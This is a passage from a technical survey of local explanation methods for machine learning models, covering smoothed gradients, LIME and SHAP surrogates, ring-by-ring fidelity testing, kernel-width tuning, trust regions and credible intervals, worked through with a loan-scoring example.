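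Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, make this objection general. They treat a smoothed explanation as the exact gradient of some other function $\tilde f$, usually one that nobody has written down, and define the explanation gap as

$$\int \lVert \nabla f(x) - \nabla \tilde f(x) \rVert^2 \, dx$$

The plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition. Since $\tilde f$ is usually unavailable, they instead measure the average spatial frequency of the explanation map, which is higher for grainy maps than for smooth ones. They estimate a method's gap by how much it changes this frequency from that of the plain gradient. For a ReLU network, in their units, the plain gradient had a frequency of 0.390 and SmoothGrad 0.286, an estimated gap of 0.104. When they trained the same design with a smooth activation from the start,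 the plain gradient had a frequency of 0.202, and SmoothGrad changed it by only 0.005.

The estimate is a weak test of faithfulness because it ignores position. A map that highlighted the wrong part of the picture in the same pattern would have no gap. The definition is sounder than the measurement. The result for the smooth network is still useful, because it shows that a simple map does not require a substitute function.

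Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, replaced the activations of an already trained ResNet50, a standard image network, with smoother ones. Its explanations became the most stable of any they tested, but its accuracy on a ten-class task fell from 77% to 10%, no better than guessing. The 2019 remedy uses such a copy only for the explanation, so users would never notice if the copy could no longer classify. The damage depends on the amount of smoothing. In the 2019 experiments, deleting the pixels that the softplus copy ranked highest hurt the original network more than deleting those the plain gradient ranked highest, so that copy had kept a good deal of relevant information.

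That result also counts against a simple trade-off between stability and faithfulness, as does an experiment in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019). On images of handwritten digits, increasing SmoothGrad's smoothing radius from 0.1 to 2.0 made the explanations steadily more stable, but their infidelity first fell and then rose. Infidelity measures how badly an explanation predicts the effect of substantial input changes on the output, whereas the 2025 definition compares the explanation with the slope at the point. I think each is right for a different use. Moderate smoothing makes an explanation describe that slope less accurately, but it can improve predictions of how the output responds to substantial input changes.

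### Straightening the network

Anyone who controls the training can avoid the objection by smoothing the network itself, so that the explained function is also the one in use. Dombrowski and colleagues tried three ways of doing this in 2020, each aimed at a different part of the bound:

- Weight decay, a standard technique that pulls all weights towards zero during training, shrinks the products of weights in $C$. It also helps ReLU networks, for which they derived a separate bound.
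- Softplus units, in place from the start of training, limit the second derivative of each unit to $\beta/4$.
- A Hessian penalty adds the squared size of the Hessian at the training images to the quantity that training minimises.

Computing the full Hessian $H$ takes one pass through the network per pixel. They instead drew a random vector $v$ with independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1 and computed $Hv$, whose average squared length equals the sum of the squared entries of $H$. Each draw takes two passes. The penalty needs softplus units, because the second derivative of a ReLU network is zero everywhere except at the kinks, where it does not exist.

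Using all three measures together raised the correlation between gradient maps before and after adding noise from 0.32 to 0.73. Applying any of them too strongly reduced accuracy. In the same year, *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* proposed a penalty that needs less computation to make the gradient change slowly.

A small Hessian can be misleading, because halving a model's output halves its Hessian without making the model any straighter. In *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) therefore divide the size of the Hessian by the length of the gradient. Multiplying this normalised curvature by the length of a small step gives roughly the largest relative change in the gradient over that step. Their networks limit how much each layer can stretch its input and use a softplus shifted to pass through zero, so that a low $\beta$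 produces a straight line instead of a huge constant. Training sets $\beta$ for each layer and penalises large values.

On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the new design lowered the average normalised curvature from 270.9 to 69.5, while accuracy stayed at about 77%. Adding a penalty on the gradient's length lowered the curvature further, to 25.3. A step of length 0.01 could then change the gradient by up to about a quarter of its length, compared with more than twice its length in the standard network. But the older combination of softplus and weight decay reached 70.4 with no loss of accuracy and less training time, so most of the new design's benefit seems to come from adding the gradient penalty.

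These results all come from images. For tables, *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) reports how many of the eight most important features, in percent, stayed in the top eight after an attack on the gradient explanation:

| Training | Adult | Bank | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.6 | 83.0 | 84.2 |
| Weight decay | 91.7 | 82.4 | 87.7 |
| Softplus | 97.4 | 95.4 | 99.5 |
| Exact Hessian penalty | 89.6 | 81.9 | 77.2 |

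Only softplus helped on all three datasets, and the Hessian penalty made the problem worse on two of them. This may be partly because a penalty at the training points does not control the bends between those points.

### Newer training methods and transformers

An explicit penalty on the input gradient can make explanations more stable, but it made training about four times slower in the 2026 comparison by Mehrpanah and colleagues. They got nearly the same result by raising the learning rate, the size of the steps by which training adjusts the weights. Training with large steps cannot settle in a narrow valley of the loss, so it ends where the loss is flat with respect to the weights. Under some assumptions, this flatness also limits curvature with respect to the input. For ResNet50, the distance between the scaled explanations of an image and its worst nearby copy fell from 0.61 to 0.10,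 and accuracy rose from 77% to 83%. The evidence for one assumption, about how signals in the layers grow with the learning rate, is a check on a small three-layer network.

The gains were smaller for a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Its distance was already 0.11 and fell to 0.07. The curvature argument does not apply to explanations of transformers that show attention weights, which describe how much the network uses each patch, instead of gradients. Attention weights normally add up to one, and their stability depends on how strongly they can concentrate on a few patches. A higher learning rate allows more concentration, so it can make attention maps less stable even though it steadies the gradients.

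Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to mislead it, also has mixed effects. Bhusal and colleagues found that it made gradient maps steadier under input noise but less steady relative to changes in the output. Blurring an early layer recovered part of the lost steadiness. On an easy set of ten ImageNet classes, accuracy was 96.3% with standard training, 70.8% with adversarial training and 66.6% with the blur added. Still, the 65 students who rated maps for two other datasets trusted the blurred version most, giving it 3.14 out of 5, compared with 2.02 for standard training. These ratings show that people prefer cleaner maps, but they don't show that people can tell which map is accurate.

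Bhusal and colleagues leave open whether such training also makes LIME and SHAP explanations more stable. It probably does for the continuous version of LIME at small widths, where the coefficients are close to the gradient. It is harder to say whether it would help with the bank's letter, because the theorems about curvature don't cover standard LIME's yes/no statements or ensembles of trees.

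## Measuring how far from its point an explanation holds

An analyst can measure how far an explanation holds by submitting the same inputs to the model and the surrogate and comparing their outputs. This works even when the analyst cannot see inside the model and so cannot compute its curvature. The result depends heavily on which inputs the analyst submits.

### What a single score averages over

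Many applied papers report fidelity as one number. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), which explains models of energy systems, computes LIME's $R^2$ on the perturbed neighbourhood of each test case and averages it over all cases. It takes a high value to mean that the coefficients represent the model's local behaviour well. But LIME's sampling settings determined where those perturbations fell, and nobody chose those settings for a particular reader.

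Burger therefore distinguishes two distributions. The software fits the surrogate on inputs from the fitting distribution, and the analyst scores it on inputs from the evaluation distribution, $\mu$. If the two are the same, a good score shows only that the surrogate learned what the software gave it to learn. If we divide the evaluation neighbourhood into separate regions $A_1, \dots, A_K$, the overall squared disagreement is

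$$D_\mu(g,f) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mu(A_k)\, D_{\mu(\cdot \mid A_k)}(g,f)$$

Each region's error counts in proportion to the share of test inputs in that region, so even a bad fit hardly affects the total if the region has few test inputs.

The half-moon experiment mentioned earlier shows how large this effect can be. Burger trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 units on 2,000 points and picked 50 places where the network gave a probability between 0.49 and 0.51. Burger then drew 3,000 perturbations around each place, with a standard deviation of 1, to fit a logistic surrogate, and another 4,500 to score it.

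| Distance from explained input | Share of test points | Squared disagreement | Target-Model Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.79 |
| All | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.74 |

The innermost region contributes only 0.0047 to the total of 0.0536, so doubling the error there would raise the total to 0.058. All 50 inputs lay on the decision boundary, where a poor fit is most likely, so the experiment doesn't show how common the problem is.

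Samples close to the explained input become rarer as the number of features grows. With two features, a normal distribution of this width puts about 4.4% of perturbations within 0.3 of its centre. With ten, it puts about one in 700 million there, so an analyst who samples this way will almost never test the area next to the explained input.

### Target-Model Skill

A squared disagreement of 0.05 is small if the model's output varies widely in the region and large if the output hardly varies. The last column of the table adjusts for this. Burger borrows the idea of a skill score from weather forecasting and compares the surrogate with a reference predictor $r$:

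$$\text{TMS}_\mu(g; r) = 1 - \frac{D_\mu(g,f)}{D_\mu(r,f)}$$

A value of 1 means the surrogate reproduces the model exactly, 0 means it does no better than the reference, and a negative value means it does worse. Burger's reference always predicts the network's average output on the fitting perturbations. If the reference instead predicts the average output on the test points, the score is the more familiar $R^2$, which *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* uses to measure fidelity.

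The constant $f(x_0)$ is probably a more informative reference for a person who has received a decision. The applicant already knows the score of 0.71, and skill against that constant measures how much the three weights improve on using that score as the prediction throughout the region. The analyst should also report the raw error, because skill is undefined when the reference has zero error, as can happen in a small region where a random forest's output is constant.

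### Standard LIME against resampled records

Burger's census experiment varies the fitting distribution and keeps the evaluation distribution fixed. The random forest had 100 trees and used six features, such as age, occupation and weekly hours. For each of 250 people, Burger fitted one surrogate to 1,500 of LIME's own perturbations and another to 1,500 draws from the 150 most similar training records. Both used LIME's weighting and regression. Burger then scored both on the 50 most similar records not used in training or fitting.

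| | Standard LIME sampling | Resampled real records |
|---|---|---|
| Squared disagreement on real neighbours | 0.0172 | 0.0064 |
| Gap at the explained input | 0.089 | 0.043 |
| Fitting inputs flagged as anomalous | 35.9% | 4.2% |
| Surrogate outputs below 0 or above 1 | 18.1% | 3.6% |

The two surrogates ranked different features first for 90% of the people, compared with 8% for a fresh draw of real records. The anomaly detector, which flags inputs unusually far from real records, flagged LIME's perturbations at about three and a half times the 10.1% rate for genuine held-out records. Only 0.2% of LIME's perturbations were physically impossible, so most of the flagged ones must have been possible but unusual.

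The comparison somewhat favours resampling, because Burger scored both surrogates on real neighbours but fitted only the resampling one to such records. The two sampling methods differ in both spread and realism, and Burger does not attribute the result to either. An analyst who wanted to know how the forest treats unusual applicants might reasonably prefer LIME's wider sample.

### Average fidelity and relevance

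Scoring by distance treats all inputs at a given distance alike. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) instead score an explanation on the cases that match its stated reasons. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it approved their loan because their income was at least 65,000 and their debts were at most 30% of income. The applicant will expect the bank to approve others who meet both conditions. If the bank refuses 2% of them, the explanation's relevance error is 0.02.

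For a linear surrogate $g$, a case $z$ matches if $g(z) = g(x_0)$. With model outputs between −1 and 1, the fidelity error $F$ and the relevance error $R$ are

$$F = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\tfrac14\bigl(g(z)-f(z)\bigr)^2\right], \qquad R = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\tfrac14\bigl(f(z)-f(x_0)\bigr)^2 \,\middle|\, g(z)=g(x_0)\right]$$

Fidelity averages over all perturbations and relevance only over the matching ones. The two are related if the surrogate is anchored, meaning that $g(x_0) = f(x_0)$. On matching cases, $g(z)$ then equals $f(x_0)$, so $R$ is simply the fidelity error within that group. The group includes every perturbation that leaves the surrogate's $k$ features unchanged. If each feature independently keeps its value with probability $p$, the group has a probability of at least $p^k$, and therefore

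$$R \le \frac{F}{p^k}$$

With five features and $p = 0.73$, relevance error can be up to 4.8 times fidelity error. A low relevance error does not guarantee a low fidelity error, because an explanation can be right about all matching cases and wrong about the rest.

Koriche and colleagues compared LIME with their own method, which finds the best anchored surrogate with at most five coefficients. They trained neural networks on 16 datasets and explained ten inputs from each. On fresh perturbations, LIME had the lower fidelity error on 14 datasets but the higher relevance error on 15, with a tie on the other. On the Nomao dataset, for example, LIME's fidelity error was 0.190 against 0.227 for the anchored surrogate, while its relevance error was 0.405 against 0.225. An analyst who ranked the methods by average fidelity would usually have picked the one that does worse on matching cases.

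The difference in relevance error must come from the features and relative weights that each method selects, which the anchoring requirement influences during fitting. Koriche and colleagues attribute the difference to the missing anchor, since in all 160 tasks LIME failed to reproduce the model's output at the explained input. The missing anchor cannot be the whole cause, because adding a constant to a LIME surrogate would anchor it without changing which cases match or, therefore, its relevance error.

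The relevance error can be low even when the weights are the wrong size, because doubling every coefficient leaves the matching cases unchanged. An applicant who wants to know how much a change in debts would alter the score still needs a test of fidelity.

### Stability checks

Stability checks compare explanations with one another instead of comparing the surrogate with the model. The simplest is to run the software again on the same input. Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, warn that users often run LIME once and accept the result. They propose two indices for repeated runs:

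- The Variables Stability Index is the average share of selected features that two runs have in common. If two runs select the same three features and another run replaces one of them, the pairs share three, two and two features, and the index is 7/9, or 78%.
- The Coefficients Stability Index uses confidence intervals to check whether a feature's coefficient is statistically the same from run to run.

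Both indices show whether the software drew too few perturbations, but they cannot detect an explanation that holds only at a single point, because a narrow fit can be very stable, as the ripple example showed. Removing the randomness also produces perfect stability. Visani and colleagues note that one variant of LIME does this by using only training records, and that it may approximate the model badly where such records are scarce.

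Another check compares the explanations of neighbouring inputs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed the local Lipschitz estimate, the fastest rate at which the explanation changes within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x_0$:

$$\hat L(x_0) = \max_{\lVert x - x_0 \rVert \le \epsilon} \frac{\lVert e(x) - e(x_0) \rVert}{\lVert x - x_0 \rVert}$$

Here $e(x)$ is the list of weights in the explanation of $x$. For continuous features, an optimiser searches for the worst neighbour. Each step requires a new explanation, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed only 40 steps for LIME and SHAP, which may be too few to find the true maximum. For categorical features, which can't change by tiny amounts, they took the maximum over nearby records in the test data. This is easy to compute but finds nothing if no record is close enough.

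In their experiments, explanations of a linear classifier were fairly stable, but those of a neural network sometimes varied considerably between close neighbours. They use the estimate only to compare methods and give no threshold for an acceptable value.

A high estimate is hard to interpret because it reflects the behaviour of both the explainer and the model. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, showed that locally smooth models lead to locally stable explanations. An unstable explanation may therefore accurately describe a model that treats similar cases differently. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give the example of an image classifier that relies partly on background noise. An engineer debugging it needs an explanation that includes the noise, but someone who wants to understand the subject of the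 pictures is better off without it. Kernel SHAP can get a non-zero estimate even on a linear model with independent features, because the share it assigns to each feature changes with the applicant's distance from the average.

A low estimate doesn't prove that an explanation is accurate either. The limit that Agarwal and colleagues proved tightens as the neighbourhood widens, whether or not the wider surrogate still fits the model. LIME's yes/no statements can have a similar effect. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) points out that two inputs with the same statements receive the same surrogate even if the model's predictions for them differ. Two applicants whose values fall in the same ranges could get the same reasons for opposite decisions, and the explanations would still pass a stability check.

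### Searching outwards from the explained input

To find out how far an explanation holds, an analyst has to compare its outputs with the model's at increasing distances from the point explained. Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) automated this in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, with an algorithm that looks for the largest box around $x_0$ in which $1 - |g(x) - f(x)|$ never falls below a chosen threshold. The algorithm enlarges the box when it finds no failure and shrinks it when it finds one. It queries only the shell between the last box that passed and the new candidate, so it does not test the same area twice.

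With a threshold of 0.75, LIME's boxes were typically much wider than SHAP's, although SHAP usually matched the model exactly at the explained input. But SHAP gives shares rather than slopes, so the width of its box depends on how one applies those shares to other inputs. For one person in a credit dataset, LIME fell below the threshold even at the explained input, so it had no valid box, while SHAP had one.

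The guarantee is probabilistic. If the surrogate fails in 0.1% of a shell, 1,000 uniformly random queries have a 37% chance of missing every failure. In a synthetic test with ten features, one version of the algorithm reported a half-width of 0.142 after ten queries per region, when the true value was 0.1. A threshold of 0.75 also allows the surrogate to be wrong by 0.25, which is enough to turn a score of 0.71 into 0.46 and a refusal into an approval.

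### A ring-by-ring procedure

Burger recommends naming the intended inputs first, then scoring the surrogate both near the explained input and across the neighbourhood, on data that the software did not use for fitting. Combined with the outward search, this gives a procedure that needs only queries and some real records:

1. List the features that the reader might change and by how much, and put all features on a common scale.
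2. Compare $g(x_0)$ with $f(x_0)$.
3. Divide the surroundings into rings of growing radius and draw the same number of fresh inputs in each. Record the average error, the largest error and the skill against the constant $f(x_0)$.
4. Sort the nearest held-out real records into the same rings, score them in the same way, and report how many each ring contains.
5. Query the model along the specific changes from the first step.

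Using equal numbers of records per ring keeps the outer region from dominating, as it did in the half-moon experiment. The records must be real because many synthetic inputs may be impossible. When Burger added normally distributed noise to five numerical census features, 73% of the results broke a physical constraint, mostly because they contained negative capital gains or losses. The last step is needed because rings average over all directions. With ten features, a typical random step of length 1 changes debt by only about 0.3, so the ring may miss a bend that matters to someone who changes only their debt.

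The analyst should compare the surrogate's probabilities with the model's, not their predicted classes. *REVEL Framework to measure Local Linear Explanations for black-box models* (2022) gives two reasons. Comparing classes would treat a surrogate output of 0.49 and a model output of 0.51 as a complete disagreement. Also, most inputs near $x_0$ belong to its class, so a surrogate can score well by always predicting that class.

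### Recognising a one-point explanation

Suppose a bank's score depends only on debt as a percentage of income, $x$, and rises steeply around 50:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x-50)/2}}$$

An applicant with debts of 50% scores 0.50. One surrogate is the tangent, with a slope of 0.125 per percentage point. Another is a line fitted over a standard deviation of about 7 points, with a slope of 0.05. Both match the model exactly at the explained input, so the second step of the procedure cannot tell them apart. The rings can:

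| Distance in points | Error of tangent | Skill of tangent | Error of wide line | Skill of wide line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 1.00 | 0.072 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.019 | 0.99 | 0.131 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.119 | 0.90 | 0.181 | 0.77 |
| 8 | 0.518 | −0.15 | 0.082 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.757 | −1.35 | 0.007 | 1.00 |

For an applicant who plans to cut debts to 40%, the tangent is a one-point explanation. It predicts a score of −0.75, which is not a probability, and assuming that the score will not change would be more accurate. One-point explanations typically have a small gap at the explained input and skill close to 1 in the first rings, but their skill falls to zero or below before the distance at which the reader will use them. Burger's half-moon surrogates had the opposite pattern, with a gap of 0.19 and skill that rose with distance. Low skill in every ring points to a different problem, such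 as a surrogate that is too simple or lacks a feature the model uses.

The count of real records in the accurate rings shows whether that accuracy matters in practice. If the tangent is accurate out to 4 points and the nearest real applicant is 6 points away, its good scores apply only to synthetic inputs. If the rings do contain real records, their number limits how low an error rate the analyst can establish. If the analyst finds no serious error in 100 randomly chosen records from a ring, the true rate of serious errors there could still be about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With ten records, it could be about 26%.

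## Choosing the neighbourhood and other remedies for one-point explanations

If an analyst finds that an explanation holds only closer to the explained point than readers will use it, the analyst can fit the surrogate on a different neighbourhood or use a nonlinear surrogate. If neither works, the analyst can publish the explanation's range or uncertainty, or ask the model's owner to train a model that is easier to explain.

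The choice of neighbourhood determines what the surrogate explains. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) notes that "local" is a loose term because it depends on a measure of distance that the application or the user may set. In *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*, Poyiadzi, Renard and Laugel (2021) compared how existing methods build their neighbourhoods and found differing views. *Green LIME* advises a small kernel width when the model is highly non-linear, but adds that a reasonable width is difficult or impossible to specify when the shape of the model is unclear, as it usually is with a black-box model.

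### Tuning the kernel width

*OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) automates the choice of kernel width. In the paper's experiments, widening the kernel made LIME's coefficients more stable between runs but lowered $R^2$. The user therefore sets an acceptable $R^2$, and the software searches for the widest kernel that reaches it.

They tried this on a model that predicts the risk of death over twenty years from 79 medical features, with a target of 0.9. One more year of age raised the predicted risk by 3.56 points for a 65-year-old but by only 0.79 for a 49-year-old. The younger person's explanation needed a narrower kernel and was less stable. The two searches took 123 and 147 seconds on a laptop. At that speed, a bank with 10,000 applicants would need about two weeks of computing.

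The method assumes that the fit only gets worse as the kernel widens, which is false for the ripple model from earlier. At $x_0 = 0$, $R^2$ is 0.9 at a width of 0.05, drops below 0.4, and returns to 0.9 at a width of 0.64, where the overall trend outweighs the ripple. Both widths meet the target exactly, so the search could return either, but the slope is 4.6 at the narrow width and 1.0 at the wide one. At the neighbouring case, 0.157, the narrow solution has a slope of −3.4. Two similar applicants could therefore still receive opposite reasons, each with the requested fit.

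Visani and colleagues also recommend removing the ridge penalty, a term in LIME's regression that pulls all coefficients towards zero. When the kernel is narrow, the perturbations' weights are so small that the penalty dominates the regression and leaves the coefficients close to zero. Removing it does no harm, because the penalty helps with noisy data and a model's outputs contain no noise.

### Sampling closer to the input

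In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) trace much of LIME's instability to the same small weights. For an image of 20 patches and LIME's default kernel width for images, 0.25, hiding a single patch cuts a perturbation's weight to $e^{-16}$, about one ten-millionth. Only about two perturbations in 100,000 keep at least 19 patches, and the rest have practically no influence.

They propose building the weights into the sampling, so that the software draws nearby perturbations more often and counts every draw equally. Another version adds normally distributed noise directly to the input, as the continuous version of LIME does. On 100 ImageNet photographs, LIME at its default width needed more than 2,000 perturbations to reach an overlap of about 0.4 (1 means identical sets) between the top 20 patches of different runs. Both new versions gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 perturbations.

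The first version may seem stable partly because it rarely changes the image. By the formula in the paper, it hides each patch with a probability of about $e^{-16}$ at the default width, so only about one draw in 440,000 would alter a 20-patch image at all. Runs that sample only the original image will agree with one another, but they provide no information about the patches. The noise version avoids this problem, but its coefficients approach the gradient as the noise shrinks, so it can produce a very stable one-point explanation.

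Tan and colleagues let the user choose the amount of noise and report that accuracy peaked at distances larger than the noise's standard deviation $\sigma$. This is unsurprising with many features, since adding noise of that size to each of $d$ features typically moves a sample about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ from the input. Ten people also rated how well the explanations of correct predictions matched their intuition, giving the new method 3.37 out of 5 and LIME 2.96, though a misleading explanation can also match intuition.

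### Sampling at the decision boundary

Even an accurate local slope can be of little use to someone who wants a different decision. In the earlier model, the score depends only on debt and rises steeply around 50% of income. An applicant with debts of 56% scores 0.95, where the slope is only 0.023 per percentage point. At that slope, the applicant would have to cut debts by 20 points to reach the cut-off of 0.50, but 6 points are enough. The tangent at the cut-off has a slope of 0.125 and correctly places the crossing at 50%.

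Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, sample around the model's decision boundary. Their method draws inputs from growing spheres around the explained input until it finds one that the model puts in another class. It then draws the surrogate's training points uniformly from a ball around the input it found.

They tested the method on random forests and scored each surrogate on inputs near the explained one, within a radius of 5% of the distance from it to the furthest case in the data. The score was the AUC, the probability that the surrogate ranks a random input of one class above a random input of the other. On credit-card default data, LIME scored 0.67 with its default kernel width and 0.70 with a width tuned for the dataset, while the boundary method scored 0.85. On online news popularity data, the scores were 0.64, 0.67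 and 0.79 respectively. Tuning the width therefore improved on default LIME much less than the boundary method did.

However, a surrogate fitted at the boundary no longer describes the applicant's own position. In the debt example, the tangent at the cut-off gives the applicant a score of 1.25. The AUC does not reflect such errors because it depends only on the order of the outputs. Reaching the nearest boundary point may also require changes that the applicant can't make, such as becoming younger. A model that predicts a quantity instead of a class has no boundary to sample.

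*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) locates the decision boundary more precisely. It starts with 150 slightly altered copies of the explained input. An adversarial attack, which searches for a minimal change that flips the model's decision, pushes each copy just across the boundary, and a second attack pushes it back. The method then fits a logistic surrogate to the resulting 300 points, which lie close to the boundary on both sides.

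Across six datasets and three kinds of neural network, ABLE's mean $R^2$ was 0.906 with its most accurate attack, compared with 0.502 for LIME. On 16 of the 18 models, at least one ABLE variant beat every rival method. But Khadka and colleagues scored each method on inputs from its own neighbourhood. ABLE's test inputs lay within 0.2 of the explained input, on a scale where each feature has a standard deviation of 1, while LIME samples far more widely. The two averages therefore measure fit over neighbourhoods of different sizes, and a one-point explanation could also score well within 0.2.

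The most accurate attack needs the network's gradients, which outsiders seldom have. A variant that uses only the model's outputs had a mean $R^2$ of 0.831 and took two to four seconds per explanation, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for LIME. The surrogate learns from class labels instead of scores, so the size of its coefficients depends partly on how closely the pairs straddle the boundary, and a bank could not present the coefficients as contributions to a score of 0.71.

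### Regions that follow the model's bends

In *MASALA*, Anwar, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) use the model's behaviour to choose the region. For each feature, their software plots the model's predictions for the training records against that feature and divides the plot into stretches where the trend is roughly straight. It then fits a linear surrogate to the records that fall in the same stretch as the explained input for every feature. Once the stretches are fixed, nothing is random, so repeated explanations are identical.

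For a model that predicts the remaining life of aircraft engines, the surrogate's average error was 35.9, against 67.0 for LIME at its best setting. For a model of air temperature, the surrogate's error was 0.50 degrees, while LIME's was 0.00 at its narrowest setting. Anwar and colleagues attribute LIME's result to a region so small that a line can fit the model almost exactly within it. But they measured error only at the explained input, where a one-point explanation has no error, so their experiment does not show whether adapting the region makes an explanation hold further out.

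The method also examines one feature at a time. If a model's output is $x_1 x_2$ and $x_2$ is positive as often as negative, a plot against $x_1$ shows no trend, even though the slope in $x_1$ can be steep in either direction. Data are also likely to be thin. Dividing each of ten features into five stretches gives nearly ten million combinations, so an unusual applicant may share a combination with very few records.

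### Surrogates that bend

A linear surrogate cannot follow a curve, whichever neighbourhood it is fitted on. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, replace the line with a sum of hinge functions such as $\max(0, x - t)$, which is flat below $t$ and slopes above it. Their method, HF-LIME, draws each perturbation by picking a random direction and then a distance, with shorter distances more likely when the kernel is narrow.

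Tests on five datasets, with three kinds of model and six kernel widths, compared HF-LIME with LIME and with LEMON, an earlier method that samples in the same way as HF-LIME but fits a straight line. HF-LIME's average error was 32% below LEMON's and 64.8% below LIME's. LEMON's error was already 47% below LIME's, so better sampling reduced the error more than letting the fit bend did.

The benefit also depends on the model. These are the typical errors, in units of probability, on a credit dataset with 15 features:

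| Model and method | Width 0.1 | Width 0.5 | Width 1.0 | Width 2.9 (default) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, LIME | 0.092 | 0.205 | 0.169 | 0.320 |
| Forest, LEMON | 0.045 | 0.095 | 0.150 | 0.145 |
| Forest, HF-LIME | 0.018 | 0.049 | 0.074 | 0.090 |
| Network, LIME | 0.032 | 0.258 | 0.269 | 0.650 |
| Network, LEMON | 0.013 | 0.152 | 0.250 | 0.321 |
| Network, HF-LIME | 0.009 | 0.140 | 0.234 | 0.308 |

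The bends cut the error substantially at every width for the random forest, but hardly helped beyond the smallest width for the neural network. An error of 0.3 is larger than the gap between a score of 0.71 and a cut-off of 0.50.

A surrogate with a few bends can give a more useful explanation. In the debt model, a surrogate with bends at 46% and 54% would show that each point of debt counts about 0.095 between those values and about 0.019 between 40% and 46%. An applicant with debts of 50% could use this to plan a cut to 40%, a change for which the tangent was badly wrong. The ripple model changes direction about six times per unit of $x$, so a surrogate that followed it closely would need a separate slope for each stretch, and few applicants would read a letter that listed them all.

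Shrestha and colleagues keep explanations short by combining the coefficients of all the hinges that involve a feature into one number, which can undo the improvement. For example, the line $y = x$ equals $\max(0, x) - \max(0, -x)$, whose coefficients are +1 and −1. Adding the coefficients gives the feature an importance of 0, and adding their absolute values gives 2. Both numbers are wrong because the true slope is 1, even though the surrogate reproduces the model perfectly. The experiments measured only how well the surrogates fit, and the researchers did not test the lists of feature importances on users, so the lower error is a reason to prefer the new surrogate but not necessarily the lists derived from it.

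### Publishing the range

The review *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) considers surrogates most reliable where the model is close to linear, and recommends that analysts state the neighbourhood, report the fit and check stability. Dhurandhar and colleagues go further by searching for a trust region, a box around the explained input within which the explanation holds. With a tolerance of 0.05, the tangent for the applicant with debts of 50% holds from about 47% to 53%. If the letter included that range, the applicant could see that the slope should not be used for a cut to 40%.

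If the analyst knows a limit $l$ on the model's steepness, part of the range needs no queries. Suppose a surrogate with coefficients $\alpha$ matches the model at $x_0$. Over a distance $r$, the surrogate's output changes by at most $\lVert\alpha\rVert r$ and the model's by at most $lr$, so the surrogate stays within a tolerance $t$ out to

$$r = \frac{t}{\lVert \alpha \rVert + l}$$

For the debt model this gives a guaranteed range of 0.05/(0.125 + 0.125) = 0.2 points. The true range is nearly 3 points, so the guarantee is very cautious.

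The rest of the search relies on queries. One version concentrates them around the inputs where the surrogate has done worst so far. This version worked best for images with tens of thousands of values, while random queries were enough for up to about 100 features.

Reusing one explanation for several applicants can save queries. On a home-loan dataset with 23 features, it saved about 80% of the queries LIME would have needed to explain each applicant separately. This loosened the guarantee somewhat, because an applicant counted as covered if the top 60% of their features, as ranked by LIME, fell inside the box. Fresh explanations for applicants inside a box shared 85% of their top five features with the reused explanation, compared with 77% for random applicants outside. Similar top features are therefore weak evidence that two applicants belong to the same region.

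### Credible intervals

*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) introduces BayesLIME, which reports a 95% credible interval for each of the surrogate's weights to show how uncertain it is. Under the method's assumptions, the weight has a 95% probability of lying in that interval. BayesLIME also estimates how poorly the surrogate fits the model.

In a test, intervals computed from only 100 perturbations contained the coefficients from 10,000 perturbations 95.5% of the time on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records, and 96.9% of the time on a German credit dataset. The rates for a Kernel SHAP version were lower, at 87.9% and 89.6%.

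The intervals also show when to stop sampling. For a margin of $W$ on either side of a coefficient, the required number of perturbations is about

$$N = \frac{4 s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/1.96)^2}$$

where $s^2$ is the average weighted squared error of the fit and $\bar\pi$ is the average weight. With $s^2 = 0.01$, $\bar\pi = 0.5$ and a margin of 0.02, it is about 770. Halving the margin quadruples the number.

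As the number of perturbations grows, each interval shrinks towards zero, while the error estimate approaches the error of the best possible linear fit. A narrow interval therefore shows only that the software drew enough perturbations. The error estimate is more informative, but it covers only the neighbourhood used for the fit. The narrow fits to the ripple model are stable and nearly exact in their own neighbourhoods, so both measures would look good even though each explanation holds only at a single point.

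### Training a model that is easier to explain

All these methods leave the model unchanged. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2019) instead changes how the owner trains it. The method, ExpO, adds a penalty to the training loss for local explanations with low fidelity or low stability. Unlike the curvature penalties described earlier, this penalty directly targets the quality of the explanations. The owner sets its weight to balance the model's accuracy against the quality of its explanations.

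A workshop version of the paper, *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability (HILL 2019 Version)* (2019), reports that the penalty improved fidelity by at least 25% on standard datasets and a medical task, and improved stability by orders of magnitude on images of handwritten digits.
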